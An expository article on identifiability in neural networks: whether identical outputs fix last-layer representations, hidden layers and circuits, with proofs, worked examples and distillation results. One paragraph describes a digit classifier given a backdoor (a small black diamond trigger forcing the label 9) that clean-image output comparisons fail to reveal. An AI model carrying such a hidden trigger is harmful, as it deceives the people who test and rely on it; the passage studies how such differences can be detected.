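# Do identical outputs imply identical insides? Identifiable last layers, free hidden layers and circuits in neural networks

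## Ways in which two networks can be the same

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Two networks trained separately can end up giving the same outputs. Whether they also work the same way inside is a question of identifiability, which is how much a system's observable behaviour determines about the system that produces it.

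Whether identical outputs imply identical insides matters to interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if separately trained networks share their insides, lessons from analyzing small networks should carry over to the large ones in use. If they don't, researchers would do better to build automated tools and use them directly on the networks they care about. But two networks can be "the same" in at least seven ways, and a claim that holds for one often fails for another.

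### The parts of a network

Most networks are chains of layers. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a network as a composition of functions. Each function takes a vector (a list of numbers) from the previous layer and passes a new vector to the next. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The final vector is the last-layer representation, f(x), where x is the input. Every earlier layer is a hidden layer.

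To turn f(x) into an answer, the network holds one further vector g(y), the unembedding, for each possible label or token y. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The dot product of g(y) and f(x) is a single number, the logit of y. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(g(y) · f(x)) / Σ exp(g(y′) · f(x)), where the sum runs over all labels or tokens y′.

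These probabilities form the output distribution. In an image classifier, y ranges over labels such as "cat" and "dog"; in a language model, x is the text so far and y ranges over the tokens that could come next. The last layer, f(x), is much easier to prove things about than an early hidden layer because only a dot product and a softmax separate it from the output, whereas an early hidden layer is usually followed by many nonlinear steps.

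Most language models today are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe their structure in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An embedding first turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer, whose parallel "heads" move information between positions in the text, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Each layer reads the vectors and adds its result to them, so the vector at a position is always the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, the residual stream is rescaled to give f(x), which the unembedding turns into logits.

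Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in a random order. A single number, the seed, sets both, so two seeds give two separately trained networks even when the design and the data are identical. Some experiments use separate seeds for the weights and the order so that they can vary one at a time. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), each network goes through the same 200,000 training examples five times, and a "shuffle seed" sets the order within each pass. Networks with the same shuffle seed see all one million examples in the same sequence, even if their starting weights differ.

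The remaining two terms, circuit and algorithm, come from interpretability. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who isolate it, carries out some behaviour. An algorithm is the abstract procedure they say the circuit performs, such as "sort the list, then compare". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that neither is unique. Their definition doesn't require a circuit to be the smallest possible subset, because finding that subset is computationally intractable. Even the entire network, treated as one black box, therefore counts as a circuit for its own behaviour. Which algorithm a circuit is said to perform depends on how much detail the description keeps.

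### A ladder of sameness

The table lists seven levels at which two networks can match, from loosest to strictest, with a made-up example of each.

| Level | What has to match | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The share of correct answers | Each network labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly |
| Top answer | The most probable label or token for every test input | Both label all 100 photographs alike, mistakes included |
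| Output distribution on the data | Every probability, for every input in the data | Both give "cat" 0.93 and "fox" 0.04 on photograph 17, and match as exactly on the rest |
| Function | Every probability, for every possible input | The match extends to random static and to photographs nobody would take |
| Hidden layers, up to a stated class of maps | The activations, after a permitted transformation | Rotating the fifth layer of one network gives the fifth layer of the other |
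| Circuit | The components behind a behaviour, and their connections | In both, one attention head marks the name that occurs twice and a later head copies the other name |
| Weights | Every adjustable number | One file is a copy of the other |

Identical weights in identical architectures guarantee a match at every other level. Below that, no level obviously guarantees the one after it.

Equal accuracy is the weakest kind of sameness, since two networks can score the same by getting different questions right. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two seeds of a language model that are each 60% accurate but whose predictions coincide on only 20% of the test. This is the smallest overlap possible, because two sets that each cover 60% of a test must share at least 20% of it. Agreement on individual answers therefore needs its own measure. *PolyPythias*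 (2025), a study of fifty training runs of small language models, uses Cohen's kappa, which equals 1 when two seeds choose the same answer to every multiple-choice question and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

Two networks can give the same top answers but different probabilities. Doubling all of a classifier's logits never changes which label ranks first, but in a choice between two labels it can raise the top label's probability from 60% to 69%. This distinction is easy to miss because benchmarks mostly record top answers, while the identifiability theorems start from the full distribution.

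Two networks that give the same outputs on the training data may give different outputs on other inputs. The networks in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* learned to classify strings of parentheses, and two rules fit the training examples. One rule accepts a string if its parentheses nest properly, the other if it has as many opening as closing ones. On a test set made up entirely of strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of each but don't nest, a network with the nesting rule rejects everything and a network with the counting rule accepts everything.

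Disagreement of this kind can also be deliberate. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a digit classifier with a backdoor that made it label any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images before and after the change does not reveal the backdoor. For networks built from multiplications instead of the usual nonlinear functions, they can compute a similarity score from the weights alone that equals 1 exactly when the two functions agree up to a positive factor. In their assessment, no tractable measure appears to do the same for ordinary networks. So the claim that two networks compute the same function is usually an assumption in a theorem and is rarely checked.

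Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. They found that networks can compute the same function with dissimilar hidden layers, and can also have similar hidden layers while computing different functions. The ladder is therefore not strict, because a match among hidden layers does not guarantee a match in function. For example, changing only the weights after a hidden layer can change the function while leaving that layer the same.

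Whether two networks are the same "up to a stated class of maps" depends heavily on which maps the class includes. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so almost nobody counts reordering them as a difference, but researchers have to choose which other maps to allow. Klabunde and colleagues list the usual candidates, which include permutations of the neurons, rotations and reflections, uniform rescaling, and any invertible linear map. A general linear map can distort the distances and angles between the activations for different inputs, while a rotation preserves them.

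Some researchers favour the wide class of linear maps because a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo any of them. Others object that this class can make the comparison uninformative, because a linear map can turn almost any set of activations into any other when a layer has more neurons than the experiment has inputs. They also note that training is sensitive to linear changes, and prefer to allow only rotations and reflections. Outputs need no such allowance because each has a fixed meaning. A measure that ignored permutations of the outputs would treat a network that predicts "cat" with near certainty as equivalent to one that predicts "dog" with near certainty.

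Matching hidden layers do not imply matching circuits either. A transformer's residual stream is a sum, and different terms can add up to the same total. Two transformers could therefore have identical residual streams after every block even though their attention heads contribute differently.

Two networks can share a circuit and still have different weights. The circuit is only part of each network, and everything outside it may differ. Even if the circuit included the whole network, the weights could differ. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can rotate the residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

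Two networks can also run the same algorithm, but this kind of sameness doesn't fit neatly on the ladder. Sun and Toneva wrote six transformers by hand, each of which decides whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and check the result, while the other two count and look for duplicates. From each transformer they generated 100 variants with the same procedure but different architectures and weights. All 600 models score above 96%, so accuracy doesn't show which of them sort. Knowing a model's procedure also reveals little about its weights. Identifying a model's circuit isn't enough to determine its algorithm either, because, according to earlier work they cite, one circuit may fit several algorithms and vice versa.

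### Two senses of identifiability

The term "identifiable" comes from statistics. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) quotes the textbook definition, in which a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different probability distributions. Anyone who knew the distribution exactly could then work out the parameter. The weights of a neural network are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs.

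Researchers therefore ask the weaker question of whether the outputs determine a network's representations up to some class of maps, meaning that the representations of any two networks with equal outputs differ only by a map from that class. The smaller the class, the more the outputs determine. An identifiability theorem specifies the observations, the properties to be determined from them, and the differences to ignore. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also makes the point that such results give a class of internal structures consistent with the evidence, without identifying which one is the true structure.

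"Identifiability" has two meanings in the literature, which Nelson and colleagues call statistical and structural identifiability. A model is statistically identifiable if every training run that reaches the best possible loss (the error that training minimises) arrives at the same representations, up to the stated maps. It is structurally identifiable if those representations also match the hidden factors that generated the data, such as the position and colour of the object in an image. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) uses the structural sense in its definition, with recovery of the "ground-truth generative factors" as the goal. *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction but uses the terms relative and absolute identifiability.

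An example from Nelson and colleagues shows the difference between statistical and structural identifiability. Suppose y depends on x along a curve, and several analysts each fit a straight line to unlimited data. They will all find the same slope, so the slope is statistically identifiable, but none of them will have recovered the curve. Structural identifiability is the stronger property, and it requires assumptions about where the data came from that are hard to verify.

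Whether equal outputs imply equal insides is a question about consistency between networks, and two networks could match perfectly while both misrepresent the world. It is easy to cite the wrong theorems on this question, as Reizinger and colleagues warn in discussing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture that networks of many kinds are converging on one shared representation. The conjecture compares trained networks with one another, while most identifiability theorems compare a trained network with an assumed source of the data.

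Statistical identifiability also differs slightly from the question of equal outputs, because its definition starts from a shared training objective. The difference disappears when all the best solutions to that objective have the same output distribution.

### Universality, and a puzzle about hidden layers

Interpretability researchers call agreement between networks universality. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines it as several models developing the same features and circuits, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The paper also repeats an idea from earlier work on vision networks, that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and find each one in any new model.

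Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of universality. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training. Weak universality is the claim that the solutions share common principles, but each model implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. For example, every trained network might use circuits from the same family, while the particular circuits it learns vary randomly with the seed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, reports evidence for the weak form but not for the strong one.

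Either form is a claim about the inside of the network. The best-known theorems prove that, under certain conditions, two networks with the same output distribution have last-layer representations that differ only by an invertible linear map, but they do not cover earlier layers or circuits. Yet Nelson and colleagues open their paper with the "surprising stability" of internal representations across models, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists types of attention head that recur across language models. The review also reports a case in which two sets of starting weights led to qualitatively different circuits for modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

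So the insides of different networks match in some places but not others, and the standard theorems do not predict these matches. However, Nelson and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for hidden layers, which allows for some error. It requires that the later layers not stretch or squeeze distances very much, a condition they describe as difficult to test.

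## What equal output distributions fix at the last layer

The guarantee for the last layer is an exact theorem with a short proof. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved it for a family of networks that includes most classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, give an if-and-only-if version.

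### The theorem

Take two networks that both use the softmax formula. One has last-layer representations f(x) and unembeddings g(y), and the other has f′(x) and g′(y). Both networks have the same labels, and their vectors have the same number of entries, d. (Many networks also add a constant to each logit. The formula covers these too, because one can append a 1 to f(x) and the constant to g(y).)

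Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes no probability. The probabilities therefore depend on the unembeddings only through each label's difference from a reference label y₀, which can be any label. This difference is the shifted unembedding, g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀).

The diversity condition requires that the last-layer representations and the shifted unembeddings each span the whole d-dimensional space. For the representations, this means that there are d inputs for which none of the representations is a weighted sum of the others.

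Suppose the first network meets this condition. Then the two networks give the same probability to every label on every input if and only if there is an invertible d × d matrix A such that, for every x and y,

f(x) = A f′(x) and g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀ g₀′(y),

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The theorem has content because one matrix must work for all inputs at once. For a single input it would be trivial, since some invertible matrix takes any nonzero vector to any other.

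### The proof

One direction has a short proof. If the two equations hold, A and A⁻ᵀ cancel in the dot product, so g₀(y) · f(x) equals g₀′(y) · f′(x). All differences between logits then match, and so do the probabilities.

The other direction starts from equal probabilities. Dividing the probability of a label y by that of the reference label removes the sum in the softmax formula, because the sum is the same for both labels. Taking the logarithm leaves

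log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = g₀(y) · f(x).

The left side is the same for both networks, so

g₀(y) · f(x) = g₀′(y) · f′(x).

Each label supplies one such equation, and f(x) has d unknown entries. By the diversity condition, some d labels have linearly independent shifted unembeddings. Let these be the columns of a matrix L, and let the second network's vectors for the same labels be the columns of L′. The d equations then become

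Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

Since L is invertible, f(x) = A f′(x), where A = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ. The matrix A depends only on the unembeddings, so it is the same for every input x.

A must also be invertible. Otherwise, every f(x) would lie in a subspace of fewer than d dimensions, contradicting the other half of the diversity condition. Substituting f(x) = A f′(x) into the equation for a single label then gives the relation between the unembeddings.

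Roeder and colleagues' original proof assumed that both L and L′ were invertible, but the later version requires only one of the networks to meet the diversity condition. Nielsen and colleagues also show that choosing a different reference label or a different set of d labels gives the same A. The unembeddings have one further freedom, since adding the same vector to all of them changes no probability. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes this shift in its version of the theorem and proves that both the matrix and the shift are unique.

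Once A is found, the proof treats each input separately. So if two networks agree only on the inputs in a dataset, the conclusion still holds on that dataset, provided the representations of those inputs span the space.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose two networks classify photographs using three labels. For one photograph, the first network has f = (1, 2) and the second has f′ = (2, 1). Their unembeddings are as follows.

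| Label | g | g′ | Logit in both networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Fox | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The second network doubles the first entry of f and halves the second entry, then halves the first entry of each unembedding and doubles the second. Both networks give cat a probability of 86.7%, dog 11.7% and fox 1.6%.

If the networks give the same probabilities for every photograph, the unembeddings determine how f and f′ are related. With fox as the reference label, the equation for dog is f₂ = 2f₂′, where the subscript picks out an entry of the vector. The equation for cat is 2f₁ + f₂ = f₁′ + 2f₂′, and subtracting the first equation leaves 2f₁ = f₁′. So A always halves the first entry of f′ and doubles the second. If another photograph has f = (3, 1), the second network must have f′ = (6, ½), and the logits for cat, dog and fox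 are 7, 1 and 0 in both networks.

The angle between the two photographs' representations is 45° in the first network but about 22° in the second. Equal outputs therefore don't fix angles or distances. Since A can also mix the entries of a representation, they don't fix what an individual neuron in the last layer responds to either. They do fix any property that every invertible linear map preserves, such as whether one photograph's representation is the average of two others.

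### When the representations do not fill the space

Deleting the label "cat" from the example breaks the diversity condition. The only shifted unembedding left besides the reference is (0, 1) for dog, and its dot product with f does not depend on f's first entry. The network could store anything in that entry, including a scrambled nonlinear function of the photograph, without changing any probability.

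In general, d dimensions require at least d + 1 labels. Language models usually have more than enough: GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and representations with at most a few thousand entries. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues therefore consider the condition easy to satisfy (*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, 2025). Roeder and colleagues add that randomly chosen unembeddings satisfy it with probability one. An image classifier with ten labels and 512 entries in its last layer cannot satisfy it, because ten labels give at most nine independent differences.

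*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) describes what equal output distributions still fix when the condition fails. It splits f(x) into a part that can affect some dot product with a shifted unembedding and a part that never does, and it splits the unembeddings in the same way. The number of dimensions in the part that can affect these dot products is the model's effective complexity. Two models have the same output distribution if and only if their effective complexities are equal and suitable invertible linear maps connect the parts that can affect the dot products. The rest of f(x) can differ between the models in any way.

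This result also covers models whose representations have different sizes, which the original theorem excludes. A model with three-dimensional representations can have the same output distribution as one with two-dimensional representations if the first uses only two of its dimensions to tell labels apart. The two models must have the same vocabulary, though Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for the tokens that two different vocabularies share.

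They also point out that trained models look more orderly than their theorem requires. Researchers often plot the directions in which representations vary most and find regular patterns, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" running parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Large distortions in the free part would dominate such plots, so they must be small in these models, either because the diversity condition happens to hold or because the training method or the architecture favours orderly solutions.

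### From the same training data to the same distribution

The theorem assumes equal outputs, which training on the same data doesn't guarantee. The usual argument for equal outputs is that two networks that both learn the true distribution of the data must agree, which requires perfect training and enough dimensions to express that distribution. Marconato and colleagues note that softmax models can never express the distribution of real text exactly, because they give every sequence of tokens a probability above zero and some sequences never occur.

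Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, studied last layers with too few dimensions. In their setting, hidden factors generate the inputs, and the logits of the true label probabilities are a linear function of n′ independent combinations of those factors. If the last layer has at least n′ dimensions, every optimal network represents these combinations linearly, plus a free part that the output ignores. If it has fewer, the best network is generally a nonlinear function of the factors. In tests with n′ = 8 and last layers of 2 to 10 dimensions, nonlinear networks matched the true probabilities better than linear ones below eight dimensions, and both matched them almost perfectly from eight upwards.

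This limits structural identifiability, but the theorem about two networks still holds. The limit invalidates the argument that two networks must agree with each other because both match the truth.

Equal accuracy and agreement on every top answer are much weaker premises than equal output distributions. Multiplying f(x) by a different positive number for each input leaves the ranking of the logits unchanged, but in general no single matrix could undo this scaling.

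In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Two of the networks had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but arranged the classes differently. The cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one network, and between the automobiles and the horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means they differ only by an invertible linear map and 0 means they have no linear relation. However, their output distributions were also far apart, so this case shows only that similar performance does not guarantee similar representations.

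### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained networks almost never have exactly equal output distributions, so in practice it matters whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equal last layers. Early experiments gave some evidence that they do. Roeder and colleagues built an artificial task with 18 labels that their networks could learn perfectly, and trained two networks on it from different random weights. After about 4,000 steps, the two-dimensional last layers matched almost exactly up to a linear map. In a harder task with image patches, the match improved with more data or wider networks.

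They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found the last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, since the four models have representations of different sizes and don't have equal outputs.

The answer depends on how one measures "nearly equal". The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two networks' probabilities over all labels, weighting each label by the first network's probability. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small while the last layers are far from linearly related.

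In the construction's first network, all unembeddings have the same length, ρ, and point in different directions. Each input's representation is closest in direction to the unembedding of its top label. The second network shuffles the unembeddings among the labels, so "cat" might get the vector that "ship" had. It moves each input's representation along with the unembedding of its top label, keeping the angle between them the same. Some shuffles change which labels are next to each other, and then no linear map takes the first network's representations to the second's.

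As ρ grows, both networks' probabilities for the same top answers approach 1 and the KL divergence approaches 0, although the representations f(x) and f′(x) don't change. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

This construction doesn't contradict the theorem, because the divergence never reaches exactly zero. But the proof solves for f(x) using the log-probabilities of d labels besides the reference, including labels so unlikely that they barely affect the KL divergence. Suppose one network gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a photograph of a cat and another gives it one in a billion. That label adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence, but its log-probability differs by 6.9 between the networks, which can change the solution for f(x) substantially.

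The same construction applies to the ordinary training loss. When each input in a dataset has a single correct label, two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have last layers with no linear relation.

### A distance that works

Nielsen and colleagues restored the link in 2026 by measuring the logits directly. They first shift the unembeddings so that each input's logits sum to zero, which removes the arbitrary constant. The logit distance, D, is the square root of the average squared difference between the two networks' lists of logits. If r is the mean canonical correlation between the last layers, then

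r ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ),

where μ is the variance of the first network's logits in the least variable of the d directions that its representations provide. If d = 2, μ = 0.5 and D² = 0.1, for instance, the correlation must be at least 0.9. When D is zero, the correlation is 1. The bound becomes weak when μ is small, that is, when the network barely uses one of its dimensions. This is a graded version of the diversity condition, which only distinguishes between dimensions that a network uses and dimensions that it doesn't.

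The KL divergence limits the logit distance if both networks always give every label a probability of at least some τ > 0, and a weaker limit holds if only one of them meets this condition. When both do, D² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million and the guarantee is of no practical use for a language model.

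The 2026 paper also tests the difference through distillation, which trains a "student" network to copy a "teacher" network's outputs. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher, and others the squared logit distance. The datasets were an artificial task with seven labels, photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), and synthetic images of birds in 33 classes (SUB).

| Dataset | What the student minimised | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
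| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Artificial | Logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 |
| SUB | Logit distance | 92% | 0.99 |

The two kinds of student are almost equally accurate, but their last layers are very different. On the bird images, the teacher had also learned to represent attributes such as the colour of a bird's crest. A new linear classifier identified the correct attribute from the teacher's last layer 92% of the time. The figure was 72% for students that matched logits and 6% for students that minimised the KL divergence, compared with about 3% for guessing.

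These results don't completely isolate the effect of the choice of measure. On the artificial task and the bird images, the students that matched logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so some of the gap may come from better training overall. The experiments also don't include language models, which are the networks most likely to meet the theorem's conditions. Another drawback of matching logits is that a student that copies the teacher's logits for very unlikely labels may be copying noise.

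Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that does not depend on the network. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect separately trained networks to have similar last layers, though they often do. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else contributes, such as the early phase of training. Width may also matter, since in their 2025 experiments, with twenty seeds at each of several widths, wider networks had both closer output distributions and more similar last layers.

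### Where the hidden layers drop out

The proof's first equation is g₀(y) · f(x) = g₀′(y) · f′(x), where f(x) is the output of everything before the unembeddings. From there, the proof uses only the value of f(x), so it makes no difference whether a network computed that value in 12 blocks or 48, or looked it up in a table. Nielsen and colleagues present this as a strength of the theorem, because it lets them compare networks with different architectures and any number of hidden layers. But it also means that the theorem places no direct constraint on the hidden layers.

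Repeating the proof one layer earlier doesn't work. Suppose h(x) is a hidden layer and the function r stands for all the layers between it and the last one, so that f(x) = r(h(x)). For two networks with equal outputs, the theorem gives

r(h(x)) = A r′(h′(x)).

The proof could solve for f(x) because each logit is a linear function of it. There is no general way to solve for h(x), because r and r′ are usually nonlinear, may differ from each other, and may send different values of h(x) to the same f(x). Nelson and colleagues therefore needed a separate theorem, with an extra condition on the later layers, for their approximate guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues called identifiability for intermediate layers an open problem in 2025.

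Related theories about why networks represent concepts as directions also have guarantees only for the last layer before the unembeddings, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Experiments often find the clearest directions much earlier. In one study the survey describes, linear classifiers for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer language model.

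## How one function can have many hidden layers

Two networks with equal outputs must have the same last layer, r(h(x)), up to a linear map. But their hidden layers h can differ, because a change in the later layers r can cancel a change in h.

### Undoing a change in a later layer

Take any invertible map T. Build a second network whose hidden layer is T(h(x)) and whose later layers first apply T⁻¹ and then r. Its last layer is

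r(T⁻¹(T(h(x)))) = r(h(x)),

so both networks give the same output for every input, although their hidden layers differ by T.

When T is a matrix, the next layer can undo it without any extra neurons. That layer already multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and replacing W with WT⁻¹ cancels T. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give this argument for a fully connected layer. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, apply it to any layer of a pre-trained network and conclude that if a linear formula for some quantity needs only a few of a layer's neurons, it will need all of them after almost any invertible linear map. So you can't tell from a network's outputs how many neurons it takes to read a quantity from a hidden layer.

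T doesn't have to be linear. Suppose a hidden layer has one neuron, with activations −1, 0 and 1 for three inputs, and T doubles positive numbers but leaves the others alone. The new activations are −1, 0 and 2, and no linear map turns the old list into the new one, even with an added constant. Yet two extra neurons can undo the change. They use ReLU, a common nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

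T⁻¹(z) = ½ ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

The last layer has no such freedom, because the dot product that follows it can undo only linear changes.

### What limits the choice of hidden layer

A hidden layer must keep inputs distinct if they need different outputs, but it may merge inputs that share an output. Two networks can merge different inputs, in which case no map T connects their hidden layers.

Two networks with different hidden neurons can both compute XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs a and b is 1. Network A adds the outputs of its hidden neurons, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). Network B has the hidden neurons ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), and subtracts twice the second from the first.

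| a, b | Output of both | Hidden layer of A | Hidden layer of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

Network A's hidden layer has the same values for the two inputs with output 0, and network B's has the same values for the two inputs with output 1. Neither hidden layer is a function of the other. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses XOR because the different ways of computing it discard different information.

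Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that if two hidden layers hold the same information about the input, they also hold the same information about any task that depends on the input. Two layers can, however, hold the same information about a task but different information about the input, because each network can discard different details that are irrelevant to the task. The result concerns what ideal later layers could extract, so it is compatible with the finding that networks with similar hidden layers can compute different functions.

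The capacity of the later layers is another limit, because they have a fixed number of neurons and undoing a complicated T may take more computation than they can do. Almudévar and Ortega describe this using "usable information", the amount by which a representation improves the predictions of a restricted family of predictors, such as linear ones. A hidden layer may contain all the information the task requires but have little usable information for the layers that follow it.

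Lampinen and colleagues take homomorphic encryption as the extreme case. It lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and each step yields an encrypted version of what the ordinary computation would have produced. The activations of such a system would look like noise even though the underlying computation was orderly. But computing this way is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that computational demands of this sort may lead real networks to use simpler and more similar representations.

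The architecture also limits the choice of T, because the earlier layers must be able to produce T(h(x)). ReLU activations are never negative, so a ReLU layer cannot output a rotated version of h if the rotation makes any entry negative. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, calculate which maps a given architecture allows. The choice of T narrows further if the later layers must roughly preserve distances, which is the condition in Nelson and colleagues' theorem.

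### A two-dimensional example

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden layer, then multiplies the hidden layer by W₂ to get the output. If the task is to return the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, any invertible W₁ works as long as W₂ is its inverse. The table compares a balanced choice with a lopsided one, where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

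| | Balanced network | Lopsided network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W₁ | diag(1, 1) | diag(10, 0.1) |
| W₂ | diag(1, 1) | diag(0.1, 10) |
| Hidden activations | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) |
| Diagonal of the similarity matrix | 1 and 1 | 100 and 0.01 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 200.02 |

The similarity matrix holds the dot product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. Researchers like to compare networks through these matrices because rotating a hidden layer leaves them unchanged. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks, is a popular score of this type. It subtracts the average activation, compares the two resulting matrices, and equals 1 when they match up to a uniform scale. If the data also include (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the CKA between the balanced and lopsided networks is 0.71, but their mean canonical correlation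 is 1 because a linear map connects the hidden layers.

The same thing happens in real networks. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes inserting a linear layer into the middle of a trained network. The layer initially left the activations unchanged. Further training then adjusted it to lower the CKA between the activations before and after it, while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, when such layers joined two different networks, CKA averaged 0.92 for one architecture and 0.88 for another. By this score, the network was less similar to its altered copy than different networks usually were to each other.

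Klabunde and colleagues report a more drastic case, in which moving the activations of a single input reduced the CKA between two initially identical representations almost to zero. The classes remained as easy to separate as before. Both experiments preserved only performance, not the whole output distribution.

### Every solution of a linear network

Braun and colleagues worked out the complete set of optimal two-layer linear networks for any training data. Let the columns of X be the inputs and the columns of Y the targets, so that H = W₁X contains the hidden activations. The networks minimise the mean squared error, and the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is smaller. A network is then optimal exactly when

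W₂W₁Σₓₓ = Σᵧₓ,

where Σₓₓ is the average of xxᵀ over the data and Σᵧₓ is the average of yxᵀ. The weights enter only through the product W₂W₁. So for any invertible matrix Q, one can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ and still have an optimal network.

These replacements don't generate all the solutions. Some directions in the input space matter to the task, some vary in the data but are irrelevant, and some never occur in the data at all (a pixel that is black in every training image, for instance). Braun and colleagues show that the first layer of every optimal network has the form

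W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ.

The data determine V, which holds the relevant directions, and S, which holds their strengths. Q can be any matrix of the right size with linearly independent columns. Pᵢ picks out the irrelevant part of an input, and Pᵤ picks out the part that never occurs. Γ₂ is arbitrary. Γ₁ is nearly arbitrary, but it must allow W₂ to cancel whatever the irrelevant part of an input would add to the output.

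To see the cancellation at work, suppose the input is (x₁, x₂) and the target is just x₁. One optimal network has the hidden layer

h = (x₁ + 5x₂, x₂)

and the output h₁ − 5h₂, which equals x₁. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently and equally, x₂ accounts for 25/26 of the variance of the first hidden neuron. Someone studying that neuron would conclude that it responds mainly to x₂, which has no effect on the output.

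Braun and colleagues then distinguish four classes of solution. All four minimise the training error, and three also minimise something else. In the table, ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Class | What else it minimises | Similarity matrix on the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |
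| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |

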